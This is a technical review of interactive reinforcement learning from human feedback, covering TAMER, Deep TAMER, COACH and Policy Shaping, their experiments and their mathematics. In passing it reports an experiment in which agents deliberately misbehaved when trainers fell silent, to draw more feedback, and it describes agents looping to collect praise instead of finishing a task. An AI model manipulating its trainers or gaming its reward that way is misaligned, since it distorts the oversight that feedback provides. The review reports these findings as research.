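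In the first experiment, 27 people knew that they were teaching an agent. Another 30 believed they were criticising a recording of an agent learning, although their feedback was training a live one. The researchers thought that teachers might stop giving feedback as soon as the agent seemed good enough, in which case deceiving them would be useful. But they also thought that teachers might be more attentive than critics and train better agents.

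The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents played about equally well. An experiment can fail to find a statistically significant difference because it was too small, so the researchers also calculated how strongly the data favoured no difference over a range of possible differences. The ratio was a little over 4 to 1 for both measures, which is moderate evidence that the roles had similar effects.

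This fits TAMER's view of feedback. Critics who believed they were watching a recording had no reason to adjust their signals to influence the agent, yet their signals worked as well as the teachers'. The same may not hold for faster tasks or other algorithms. The critics also saw the agent improve, so their standards could have risen as the teachers' did.

In the second experiment, the agent misbehaved when trainers went quiet, to get more feedback from them. The program tracked how often the trainer had responded to recent moves, giving most weight to the latest. If a trainer who had responded to every move skipped one, this measure fell from 1 to about 0.2, and a second skip took it to about 0.04. As it fell, the agent became more likely to choose a move it predicted the trainer would like less, sometimes the worst one available.

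This *reactive* group had 30 trainers. Another 30 trainers had agents that misbehaved just as much, but at times determined by the silences of a matched trainer in the reactive group. This separated the effect of misbehaving in response to the trainer from the effect of misbehaving at all. Another 19 trainers had agents that always chose the move with the highest prediction.

The agents that never misbehaved learned significantly more than those in either of the other groups, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much feedback they received. Knox and colleagues had expected the reactive agents to get the most feedback and learn best from it. The misbehaviour could not have lowered the scores directly, because every agent played its best moves in the test games.

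The researchers then looked only at trainers whose agents had learned to play reasonably well, since misbehaviour is hard to notice in an agent that plays badly. Among these 36 people, the reactive group gave the most feedback, but its lead over the group with well-behaved agents was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The groups' agents did not differ significantly in how well they played.

Knox and colleagues conclude that misbehaviour can increase a teacher's attention, but the evidence for this is thin. They selected these trainers based on their results, after the experiment had assigned them to groups, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. The evidence that the well-behaved agents learned more comes from all 79 trainers and is much stronger.

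It is unclear why more feedback did not teach the agent more. Knox and colleagues suggest that feedback on bad moves teaches the agent to tell bad moves from mediocre ones, when it needs to tell the best from the second best. The simple linear model may also have become less accurate about good moves as it adjusted to fit feedback on bad ones. Or the trainers may have become frustrated and judged less carefully.

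The results also varied widely between trainers. In the ninth round of tests, 23 of the 79 agents cleared at most one line per game, while 47 cleared more than 100. The other nine fell in between, so an average score would describe almost none of the agents.

### Deep TAMER

TAMER's linear model depends on someone choosing informative features, such as the number of holes in a Tetris stack. An agent that sees only screen pixels has no such features, because a single pixel means little by itself. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a deep neural network, which can learn useful features from the pixels.

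Large networks usually need far more examples than a person can supply, so Warnell and colleagues did part of the training beforehand. They had the program play the Atari game Bowling at random and used the resulting images to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then approximately reconstructs the image from them. The compressing half reduced two successive game screens from 51,200 numbers to 100. This half then stayed fixed, so the trainer had to teach only a small network that used those 100 numbers to predict the trainer's feedback for each of the four possible actions.

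Deep TAMER also uses the signal differently. For each decision that the trainer might have meant, it tries to reduce

w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

where the weight w (no longer the list of weights in the linear model) is the probability that the signal refers to that decision. It comes from a distribution of delays, as in TAMER.

The two methods can learn different things from the same press. Suppose a press gives h = +1 and applies equally to two decisions. TAMER compares h with the average of the two predictions, so it leaves predictions of +2 and 0 unchanged. Deep TAMER compares h with each prediction separately and moves both towards +1. Warnell and colleagues think this better reflects the idea that people judge individual actions, but they did not test the change by itself.

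The weights are even over a window from 0.2 seconds to 4 seconds before the signal (0.28 to 4 elsewhere in the paper). Bowling ran at about 20 decisions a second, so each signal applied to roughly 76 decisions. Trainers gave a signal about every 25 decisions, so a typical decision fell within the windows of about three signals. Some of these signals must have been about other decisions, and the network had to learn what the relevant decisions had in common.

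A TAMER agent learns from each signal once, whereas Deep TAMER stores each signal with the decisions in its window so that it can learn from them again. The network updates as soon as a new signal arrives, which keeps the response lag short. It also updates every ten decisions on a random sample of stored feedback. Over 100 decisions, that makes about four updates from new signals and ten from stored ones.

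The store never discards feedback, even though Knox and Stone advise giving recent feedback more weight. If a trainer gives feedback at a steady rate for fifteen minutes, a third of the stored signals at the end will come from the first five minutes, and they will be just as likely to be sampled as the latest ones. This may not matter in a single short session with a fixed goal, but it would make the goal harder to change halfway through.

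### Fifteen minutes of bowling

In Atari Bowling, the player moves the bowler up or down, releases the ball, and can make it swerve once on its way to the pins. Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained a new agent for fifteen minutes. The researchers recorded how the agents' scores changed during this training.

On average, the agents overtook their trainers after about seven minutes. By the end, six of the nine agents had beaten their trainers and the other three had matched theirs. The agents' average score also passed that of a professional game tester from earlier research. Judging a throw is evidently easier than making one, at least in this game. But the trainers had played only two games themselves, so their scores were fairly easy to beat.

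Another nine people trained agents with the original TAMER on the same screen images, and their agents failed to learn a useful policy. Warnell and colleagues attribute this to the linear model, which seems likely. But Deep TAMER also used the signal differently and reused stored feedback, so the comparison can't show how much the network contributed.

Two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, Double DQN and A3C, also learned nothing useful in the same fifteen minutes. In earlier work, such methods scored only about 35 to 70 out of a possible 270 on Bowling, even after tens of millions of steps. These results date from 2017 or earlier, so they don't show how current learners would compare.

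The choice of time window also mattered. Eight people trained agents with a different distribution of delays that Knox and Stone had suggested. It puts most of its weight on the first second, and these agents did worse. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so their signals came two to four seconds after the throw or swerve they were judging. The even window puts a little over half its weight on that period, while the other distribution puts only about 1% there.

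Feedback delay therefore includes both reaction time and however long people choose to wait before they feel able to judge, and that wait depends on the task. A trainer who gave feedback as soon as the ball left the bowler's hand would be faster, but would be guessing at the result.

### How researchers classify the methods now

Later research still uses both methods. *GUIDE* uses a version of Deep TAMER with continuous feedback as a baseline, and DQN-TAMER combines TAMER with learning from the task's reward. The 2026 review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* classifies TAMER and Deep TAMER as *reward replacement* because the agent maximises predicted human approval instead of the task's reward. The review separates them from methods that add a helpful signal to the task's reward. Some of those methods can guarantee that the best policy stays the same,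 but the review lists no such guarantee for either version of TAMER.

With TAMER, the trainer alone decides what counts as good behaviour, which is useful for someone who wants control over an agent. Knox and colleagues, for example, used it to teach a robot called Nexi both to follow its trainer and to keep away. But without a task reward, the agent can't correct a trainer's mistakes or improve its play after the trainer gives up, as most of the Tetris trainers had by the fifth game.

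## COACH: feedback that depends on how well the agent is doing

TAMER assumes that a trainer judges each action on its merits, so the same action in the same situation should get much the same signal at the start of a session and at the end. There were already reasons to doubt this. Cobot's users, for instance, gave less feedback as time went on, though either boredom or rising standards could explain that. MacGlashan and colleagues found that trainers praised or criticised the same step depending on what the agent had done before it, which boredom can't explain. They built an algorithm around this finding called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, no relation to the corrective method with the same acronym). COACH treats feedback as *policy-dependent*, meaning that it reflects how an action compares with the agent's current behaviour.

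### The virtual dog

The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks, to train a virtual dog on a grid. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After every step, the participant set a slider between punishment (scolding, a mild electric shock) and reward (praise, treats). The slider started at "do nothing", and the researchers scored its position from −50 to 50.

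There were three kinds of dog. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a roundabout route, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left their dog bad, alright or good, and showed them examples of all three behaviours. The dog then walked to the goal three times. It behaved as described on the first two walks, but on the third every dog behaved like an "alright" one. All the walks followed a script, so the participants' feedback had no effect on them.

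The comparison uses the first step of the third walk, which was the same for every dog. If people judged a step only by how good it was, the three groups should have given similar feedback.

| Behaviour in the first two walks | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People whose dog had been bad tended to reward the step, while those in the "alright" and "good" groups tended to punish it. The "bad" group differed significantly from each of the other two (p < 0.01 after correction for multiple comparisons), which did not differ significantly from each other. Feedback in each group also differed significantly from zero, but the tests for the "bad" and "good" groups were one-sided, which makes significance easier to reach. MacGlashan and colleagues don't say how many people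 took part.

This is good evidence that the sign of feedback depends on how the agent has been doing, but weaker evidence that people make fine comparisons. If they did, a dog that had got worse should have received harsher feedback than one that had stayed the same, and if anything the averages show the opposite. One possible reason is that people with an "alright" dog had already punished the same step twice and watched the dog ignore them.

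It's also unclear how much of the effect came from the dog's behaviour and how much from the description, because the two always agreed. Someone told that their dog is "bad" has a low standard to judge it by before it moves, and in ordinary training nobody tells the trainer how skilled the agent is. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes that the kind of feedback people give can vary with the task and the trainer, and that instructions can alter it. Repeating the experiment without descriptions, or with false ones, would separate the two influences. The effect might well be smaller if people had to work out the dog's skill from two short walks.

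### Better than usual, or worse

The advantage function expresses this kind of judgement as a number:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average of the Q-values of the available actions, weighted by how often the agent picks each one. The advantage is positive if the action is better than what the agent usually does in state s, and negative if it is worse.

Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the agent nearly always takes the worst action, V is about 0 and the middle action gets feedback of about +5. If it nearly always takes the best action, V is about 10 and the middle action gets about −5. More generally, if the agent takes the best action with probability p and the worst one otherwise, V is 10p and the middle action gets 5 − 10p, which becomes negative once the agent picks the best action more than half the time. The best action gets 10 − 10p, which approaches 0 as p approaches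 1.

Animal trainers do much the same on purpose. They reward a trick less as it becomes routine, respond more strongly to bigger changes, and reward a rough attempt only until the animal can do better. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that feedback equal to the advantage would follow all these patterns. A learner that pools its feedback would wrongly treat these patterns as drift, even though the trainer has applied one rule throughout and the agent has improved.

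The dog experiment fits the formula only roughly. If a dog always takes the same step, that step has an advantage of 0 because it is exactly as good as the dog's usual behavior. But people gave the "alright" dog −18.3 for it, so they seem to have been comparing the dog with something better than its usual behavior.

### From a signal to a change in the policy

COACH is a modified version of the actor-critic method that controlled the prosthetic arm. In the ordinary method, the critic's estimate of how much better or worse things went than expected is, on average, equal to the advantage. If the trainer's signal already is something like the advantage, the critic has nothing left to do, and COACH puts the signal f in its place:

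Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the list of adjustable numbers that defines the policy, π(s, a) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, and α is the step size. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises that probability fastest. Dividing by the probability compensates for the extra updates that a frequently chosen action receives.

For the ball robot, θ could be one preference number for each action, with the probability of an action proportional to e raised to its preference. Stepping forward, stepping back and waiting start out equally likely. With α = 0.5, one "good" after a step forward raises its probability from 33% to 45%, and a second raises it to 55%. If the first signal had been "bad", the probability would have fallen to 23%. If the trainer gives no signal, f = 0 and the probabilities stay the same.

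Unlike TAMER, COACH doesn't learn a model to predict the trainer's feedback. The feedback's only lasting effect is a change in the policy.

The "convergent" in the name refers to a mathematical result about policy gradients. If the signal is

f = Q(s, a) − v(s)

where v(s) can be anything that is the same for every action in that state, then the average update points in the direction that increases total discounted reward. The v(s) term drops out because the probabilities of all the actions have to add up to 1, so a push that is equal for every action moves none of them. With suitable step sizes, the policy then settles at a local optimum, where no small change would improve it.

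Setting v(s) to V(s) gives the advantage, but the result allows many other offsets. A trainer who compares every action with the best one available would give −10, −5 and 0 in the example above, and COACH would still learn the right policy on average, so the harsh treatment of the "alright" dog needn't be a problem. The offset cancels only on average, though. Until enough signals have accumulated, a trainer who mostly criticises will push the policy away from whatever action it tried last, good or bad. An offset that differs between actions doesn't cancel at all, so if the trainer favours one action, the agent will learn to take it too often.

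### Six steps back

The update assumes that f refers to the current action, but a person's feedback comes after the action, and most actions get none. MacGlashan and colleagues dealt with both problems in Real-time COACH, a version they wrote for their robot.

For the delay, the program looks back a fixed six decisions of 33 milliseconds each, or 0.198 seconds. For the missing signals it uses an *eligibility trace*, a running record of recent decisions in which older ones fade:

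e ← λe + ∇π(sₜ₋₆, aₜ₋₆) / π(sₜ₋₆, aₜ₋₆)

θ ← θ + α × f × e

The fading rate λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, a press affects a single decision. The robot used λ = 0.95 for ordinary signals, so a press had its full effect on the decision made 0.2 seconds earlier and about 40% of that effect on the one made 0.8 seconds earlier.

The fixed delay of 0.2 seconds is at the bottom of the range of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds that the researchers give for human reactions, so the trace has to account for slower responses. About 60% of the total credit falls within that range, and the rest goes to older behaviour. If a trainer takes 1.5 seconds to respond, COACH still gives the intended behaviour 13% of full weight, while TAMER with an even window over that range would give it none. However, COACH gives more weight to whatever the robot did in the meantime.

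The trainer could also give a special +4 signal with a λ of 0.9999. This trace fades so slowly that a decision from two minutes earlier still has about 70% of full weight. One press therefore rewards practically everything the robot has done since training began.

### Simulated trainers of three kinds

In the published version of the paper, MacGlashan and colleagues first compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER on an eight-by-five grid, before turning to the robot. The agent had to get from one corner to another along an edge of forbidden squares. The trainers were programs, so the researchers could control exactly what the feedback meant. They ran each combination 99 times and cut off any attempt that reached 1,000 steps.

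| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only: +5 at the goal, −1 on a forbidden square | Learned well | Could fail | Poor with λ = 0, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| Approval: as above, plus +1 for each right move | Failed, because finishing would end the praise | Did well, slightly ahead of COACH | Did well |
| Advantage over the agent's current policy | Mostly floundered; still failing after 100 attempts in 14% of runs | Very poor at first; no improvement in 29% of runs | Did best |

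Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for, but COACH had the mildest failures. This is an advantage when a trainer's behaviour isn't known in advance.

The TAMER column should be read with some caution. According to the paper's update rule, this version added each signal to a running total, whereas Knox and Stone's algorithm moves its prediction towards the signal. With a running total, early praise for a mediocre move keeps counting until an equal amount of criticism cancels it out, which may explain some of TAMER's trouble in the last row. The simulated agent also chose actions at random some of the time, which Knox and Stone's agents never did.

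### Five behaviours in under two minutes each

The robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera. It could drive forward or back, turn either way, or do nothing. Hand-built detectors picked out a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top from the camera image, and the policy used their output. The trainer could not see what the robot saw. The trainer gave feedback with a Nintendo Wii controller that had buttons for +1, −1 and +4, and quick repeated presses added up to a stronger signal.

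Three of the behaviours were simple. The robot learned to follow the ball, to approach it when it was far away but back off when it was near, and to "hide" by backing away from a near ball and turning away from a distant one.

The other two behaviours required the trainer to build on something the robot had already learned. To make the robot alternate between the ball and the cylinder, the trainer taught it to approach the ball and then turn away, and separately taught it the same for the cylinder. When both objects were in the room, the robot went back and forth between them. For the last behaviour, the trainer used the ball as a lure, a technique from animal training. Once the robot followed the ball, the trainer used it to lead the robot to the cylinder and pressed +4, which rewarded the whole approach. The robot then went to the cylinder with no ball in sight.

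With COACH, each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, including checking that it worked. TAMER learned only the three simple behaviours. In every case it tended to forget earlier lessons as it learned new ones, so the trainer had to repeat the earlier ones. In the alternating task, it forgot some of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, and wandered off course.

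Two minutes is impressive for a physical robot, but these results are qualitative, with no success rates and only one trainer, a co-author of the paper who knew how both algorithms worked. This trainer tapered the feedback and varied its strength throughout, which fits COACH's assumptions but not TAMER's. TAMER also had nothing like the long trace behind the +4 button, so the researchers expected it to fail at the lure task. The robot ran a variant of COACH that adjusts action preferences directly instead of following the gradient of the policy. The researchers chose this variant because it responds faster, but the experiment therefore didn't test the exact rule that the convergence result covers.

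### How praise can make a robot stop doing the right thing

To find out why TAMER forgot, MacGlashan and colleagues set up a task that reliably reproduced the problem. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay, using many rapid presses, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer then rewarded it with a single press, and it drove forward.

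Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the rapid presses added up to +5 and the prediction for staying has settled at 5. The prediction for driving forward, with both objects in view, is 4.7, so the robot stays. One press now gives h = 1, so the error is 1 − 5 = −4. With a step size of 0.1, the prediction for staying falls to 4.6, which is below the prediction for driving forward.

TAMER had learned to predict strong praise, so weak praise counted against the action. In COACH, any positive signal, however small, makes the action it refers to more likely.

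This depends on praise coming in different strengths. If every signal in this example were +1, the prediction would settle at +1 and further +1s would not change it. But people vary their praise when an interface lets them. COACH has the opposite weakness, because a trainer who gives faint praise to mean "that was worse than last time" will strengthen the behaviour anyway.

### What the convergence result leaves out

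Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, asked whether COACH would still find the best policy if the trainer's feedback were something other than the advantage. They considered trainers who report the immediate reward of each action, and trainers who give 1 when the action matches what they want and 0 otherwise.

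They found that COACH can go wrong in both cases because it ignores the discount factor γ, and so behaves as if later rewards were worth as much as immediate ones. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five states. In effect, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once and nothing afterwards. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is the better choice only if γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0.5, the agent should go right, which is worth 10 rather than 9, but COACH goes left.

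In their abstract, Shah and colleagues extend the criticism to advantage feedback as well, but in the body of the paper they say that COACH should converge in this case, as MacGlashan's group had argued. A trainer who judges actions by their long-run consequences has already accounted for how much the future matters, so the algorithm doesn't need this as a separate input. The counterexample therefore applies only to trainers who report immediate reward, and Shah and colleagues cite Ho's experiments as evidence that people don't typically do this.

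Their alternative, episodic COACH or E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the attempt began. It also drops the fading, so each signal applies equally to every decision made so far in the attempt. They prove that, for all three kinds of feedback, E-COACH converges to a local optimum or a saddle point (where the slope is flat but improvement is still possible). The argument for advantage feedback also explains why long traces are less harmful than they seem. Whatever the agent does now, its later actions will on average be as good as usual, so their advantages average to zero, and crediting later signals to an earlier decision adds noise but no bias.

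The proof for the second alternative, approval of each correct action, assumes that the approval continues for ever, even after the agent reaches its goal. If approval stops there, the positive reward cycle returns. For example, if the ball robot is two steps from the ball and γ = 0.9, going straight there earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while stepping forward and back for ever earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which is worth about 5.3. In Shah and colleagues' simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, both E-COACH and Q-learning did well with this kind of feedback, although Q-learning had failed with very similar feedback in the earlier comparison. Whether the problem appears apparently depends on the details of the task.

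E-COACH would also be awkward for a person to use in real time. With γ = 0.99 and 30 decisions a second, a signal ten seconds into an attempt has about 5% of the effect of one at the start, and the robot spreads it over some 300 decisions. A trainer would find that their signals had less and less effect as the attempt went on, though this may be the right way to optimise discounted reward. The proofs also assume consistent signals with no delay.

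### Deep COACH

COACH on the TurtleBot needed hand-built detectors. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, replaced them with a neural network that works from raw pixels. They first trained an autoencoder, as in Deep TAMER, using 10,000 screens collected by an agent acting at random. The trainer's feedback changed only the last layers, which had at most 30 units each.

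Arumugam and colleagues tested Deep COACH in the video game Minecraft on two tasks. In one, the agent had to find a gold block in the middle of a room, and in the other it had to keep walking clockwise around the edge. The second task is hard to express as a reward. They note that an agent that earned points at each corner would stand in one corner.

Two of the authors did the training and got satisfactory behaviour on both tasks with fewer than 100 signals, in 10 to 15 minutes. Their early signals were mostly criticism, with relatively few rewards later, and they gave almost no feedback by the end. COACH is designed for feedback that tapers in this way, but these trainers knew that. There were also only five runs of the first task and three of the second, and the researchers say they are not claiming that most users would succeed.

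Deep COACH uses a delay of one decision instead of six. The paper gives this as just over a second, five times the delay on the TurtleBot, but a footnote gives a rate of four actions a second, which would make the delay a quarter of a second. The longer figure fits the rest of the paper better, because at four decisions a second, a 500-decision run in the walking task would take only about two minutes. The researchers had slowed the game down to give themselves ample time to react, and they describe the delay as something to set for each trainer and task.

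Like Deep TAMER, Deep COACH stores feedback for reuse. It keeps each signal with up to ten decisions leading up to it, and repeatedly trains on random samples from this store. This reuse suits TAMER's idea of feedback better than COACH's. If the trainer praised a middling action early on because it was an improvement, the stored praise will keep pushing the agent towards an action the trainer would now criticise. The algorithm partly corrects for this by scaling each stored decision by how likely the current policy is to make it, relative to the policy at the time. Praise for an action the agent has since abandoned therefore has less effect, but it still counts as a positive signal.

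The most useful change for the trainer is a term that keeps the action probabilities close to even. The agent always takes the most probable action, so if the top action has a probability of 36% and the next 33%, a signal or two may make it switch. Arumugam and colleagues found that the original COACH, which lacks this term, could get "locked" into repeating one action whatever the trainer did. They suspect that its simple linear policy was the cause. The update rule could also explain it, because in the three-action example with α = 0.5, a "bad" for an action with a probability of 98% lowers that probability only to 97.97%. Keeping the probabilities close to even also increases the effect of mistaken signals.

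Both Deep COACH and Deep TAMER learned to find the gold block within a few attempts, though Deep TAMER needed a lot of feedback before its behaviour changed. The original COACH sometimes never found it. On the walking task, Deep COACH patrolled steadily, while Deep TAMER kept stopping. Deep TAMER applied each feedback signal to what the agent had done between 0.2 and 2 seconds earlier. Successive windows overlapped, so signals about turning left and turning right got mixed up, and the agent sometimes swung back and forth between the two. Deep COACH sometimes cut through the middle of the room after a bad batch of stored feedback, but it nearly always recovered after a few more updates, which Deep TAMER sometimes failed to do.

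### What a trainer can tell by watching

To give feedback equal to the advantage, a trainer has to know what the agent usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues say that, strictly, this would require looking inside the learner. In practice, the trainer guesses from watching the agent, and a bad guess can reverse the sign of the feedback. In the example with actions worth 0, 5 and 10, if the agent has already learned the best action, the middle one should get −5, but a trainer who thinks the agent still prefers the worst action will give it +5.

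Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, studied these guesses directly. They interviewed nine people who were watching a learning agent, then had 34 others watch videos of two simulated robots. One robot cleaned a room without breaking the furniture, and the other pushed a box of medicine across a table. Each person saw an early, middle and late clip of each robot and estimated how much it had learned.

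On average, people did this fairly well. Their estimates rose from clip to clip, and they noticed that the cleaning robot was ahead at first and that the other overtook it, which matched the robots' actual rewards. But they explained the robots in human terms, crediting them with plans, memories and reasoning, and in the interviews with aims that nobody had programmed, such as reaching the exit safely. Some saw no learning at all. The participants could only watch, so the study can't show whether wrong ideas like these lead to worse feedback. Clips from three stages of training also make progress easier to see than it would be in a live session, where each attempt looks much like the last.

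A year later, the same group went back to these written answers in *Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) and described several recurring mistakes. People took exploration for aimlessness, overlooked gradual improvement, dismissed successes as accidents, and thought the robots were pursuing the wrong subgoals. In general, they equated learning with visible success, although an agent may be learning a great deal while it fails.

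Deep COACH could easily give this impression, because it always takes its most probable action. If the trainer's signals raise the probability of the right action from 20% to 39%, but another action still has 41%, the agent behaves exactly as before. The trainer may conclude that the feedback isn't working and change tactics, when one more signal could have changed the agent's behaviour.

Hilpert's group propose showing the trainer a running measure of how much the agent is learning. They call it Insight, and calculate it as

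Insight = (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|) / n

where each δ is the difference between what the agent expected from a recent step and what it got, and n is the number of steps in the average, five in their tests. The measure rises with pleasant and unpleasant surprises alike, so it would tell a trainer that something has sunk in but not whether it was the right thing. They have tried it only in simulation so far. It also needs an agent that keeps estimates of value, as Q-learning does. COACH keeps none, because the trainer took over the critic's job, so its designers would have to find something else to display, such as the action probabilities themselves.

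## Tests with simulated trainers who are late, silent or wrong

When people train an agent, delays, silence and mistakes occur together, and trainers can't make mistakes at an exact rate, such as one time in five. Many researchers have therefore replaced the trainer with a program that evaluates each action by a rule and delays, withholds or reverses some of its signals. They can then vary one fault while keeping the others fixed. A program can also train hundreds of agents under the same conditions, so one lucky game has little effect on the average.

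### Counting approvals

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) uses a simulated trainer to test a method designed to allow for trainer mistakes. The method reads each signal as a label, "right" or "wrong", for the action the agent has just taken. The agent doesn't add the labels up as reward, so it can't learn to repeat a loop of actions just to collect praise. The consistency C is the probability that a label is correct. A trainer with C = 0.8 gives the wrong label one time in five, at random.

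Suppose the agent has received D more approvals than disapprovals for an action in a given state. If the action was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, the probability that it is right is now

C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

With D = 2, this is 0.94 for a trainer with C = 0.8 and 0.69 for one with C = 0.6. At C = 0.5 the trainer is guessing, and the result is 0.5 however many labels arrive. Only the difference between approvals and disapprovals matters, so two approvals count as much as 51 approvals and 49 disapprovals.

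The formula shows how much feedback an unreliable trainer has to give. To be 94% certain that an action is right, the agent needs D = 2 at C = 0.8 and D = 7 at C = 0.6. D also grows more slowly at the lower accuracy, because more of the labels cancel out. When the action is right, each label raises D by an average of 0.6 at C = 0.8 and 0.2 at C = 0.6. The agent therefore needs about 3 labels from the better trainer and about 35 from the worse one. At C = 0.55 it needs about 140. A trainer who gives labels faster but less accurately can easily end up teaching the agent more slowly.

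Griffith and colleagues assume that each state has only one best action, so the probability of choosing an action is proportional to (C / (1 − C))^D. At C = 0.8 this is 4^D, so each extra approval quadruples an action's weight. If the ball robot has D = 2 for stepping forward, 0 for waiting and −1 for stepping back, the weights are 16, 1 and 0.25, and the probability of stepping forward is 93%.

The agent also learns from the task's own reward, using a version of Q-learning that estimates how likely each action is to be the best. It multiplies these probabilities by the ones from the feedback and rescales the products to add up to 1. A few labels can dominate the agent's choice of action while it has little experience, but they matter less once its own experience clearly favours one action.

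The method keeps a separate count for every action in every state, which is impossible when the agent receives camera images and rarely sees the same state twice. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the counts with a neural network that uses similar cases to estimate whether an action is right. Averaged over several simulated settings, their version matched or beat the methods they compared it with.

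### A few good labels or many bad ones

Griffith and colleagues used small versions of two video games. In Pac-Man, on a five-by-five grid, the agent had to eat two food pellets and avoid a ghost. In Frogger, on a four-by-four grid, it had to cross a road without hitting a car or landing in water. A person had marked the best action in every state, and the simulated trainer based its feedback on these marks.

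The researchers compared Policy Shaping with three methods that first turn the labels into numerical rewards. Reward shaping adds these rewards to the task's reward. Action biasing uses them only to influence the choice of action, and control sharing sometimes chooses the action from them alone. The table gives the total reward over 300 games, averaged over 500 runs, on a scale where 0 is the result without feedback and 1 is the highest possible. The first number in each pair is for Pac-Man and the second for Frogger.

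| Simulated feedback | Policy Shaping | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every action, always right | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.34 / 0.07 | 0.54 / 0.11 |
| On one action in ten, always right | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.14 / 0.03 |
| On every action, right 55% of the time | −0.01 / 0.02 | −0.33 / 0.05 | −2.87 / −0.32 | −0.47 / 0.00 |
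| On half the actions, right 80% of the time | 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.09 | −0.18 / 0.01 | 0.17 / 0.05 |

(The paper's own table attaches the wrong settings to the two middle cases, but its text makes clear which results belong to which.)

Policy Shaping benefited more from occasional labels that were always right than from ten times as many labels that were right 55% of the time. With the unreliable labels, it did about as well as an agent with no feedback, while some other methods did much worse.

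The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other methods. Griffith and colleagues gave Policy Shaping the true value of C in every case, but they tuned the others for perfect feedback and did not retune them. They also had to keep reward shaping's reward for approval very small in Frogger, because a larger one could send the agent into endless loops. In Pac-Man the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost chased it away.

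With real trainers, the designer has to guess C, the probability that a label is right. Griffith and colleagues tested different guesses with a simulated trainer who labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time. Assuming C = 0.55 made the feedback almost useless, because the agent gave it so little weight. Assuming C = 1 sped up learning in both games. But they warn that overestimating C can also leave the agent with a bad policy, especially if labels are rare, since there may be no correct label to cancel a wrong one.

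Their simulated trainer was never late. Each label referred to the action just taken, and the researchers left credit assignment for later work.

### Real people on the same game

Two years later, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tried the method with 26 people (*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, 2015). The participants watched videos of the experimenters' Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused briefly after each move to give them time. A learning agent then played 1,000 games with each person's labels, with C assumed to be 0.7.

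On one board the agents averaged 426 points without labels, 444 with labels from a program and 462 with labels from people. On the other board the averages were 354, 372 and 413. The researchers had expected the program's labels to work better. But the program was based on only one way of winning and marked any other move as wrong, even a good one, while people accepted several ways of winning. The reported margins of error are too small, because they were calculated as if 30 runs with one person's labels were 30 independent results. When each person is counted only once, labels from people still give the highest average on both boards.

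A program built to give perfect feedback can therefore be a worse trainer than a person, so these simulations don't always overstate how well the algorithm would learn from people. The study is weak evidence about real-time training, though, because the participants couldn't see the agent learn and didn't need to react quickly.

### What silence means

Cederborg's participants gave no label for about 30% of the moves. Agents learned better when the researchers counted these silences as approval than as disapproval. This was true even when participants had been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better.

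That looks like evidence that people are silent when they are satisfied, but counting silence as approval may have helped simply because it made the agent copy the videos, whose moves were better than random. When the researchers marked every move in the videos as good, ignoring what anyone had pressed, the agent did significantly better than when they marked every move as bad. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say that settling the question would require tests on other tasks.

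Loftin, Peng and colleagues, in *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014), argue that silence has no fixed meaning, because people follow different strategies. Some trainers praise right actions and ignore wrong ones, so their silence is a mild "no". Others punish wrong actions and ignore right ones, so theirs is a mild "yes". The researchers' model has three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action that seems right with probability μ₊, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability μ₋. Then

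P(silence after a right action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence after a wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

A trainer who nearly always praises right actions and seldom punishes wrong ones might have μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.085. This trainer is silent after 17% of right actions and 83% of wrong ones, so silence is about five times as likely after a wrong action. If μ₊ and μ₋ are both 0.1, silence is equally common after right and wrong actions, and the agent learns nothing from it. TAMER skips the update when there is no signal, so it treats every trainer's silence as uninformative.

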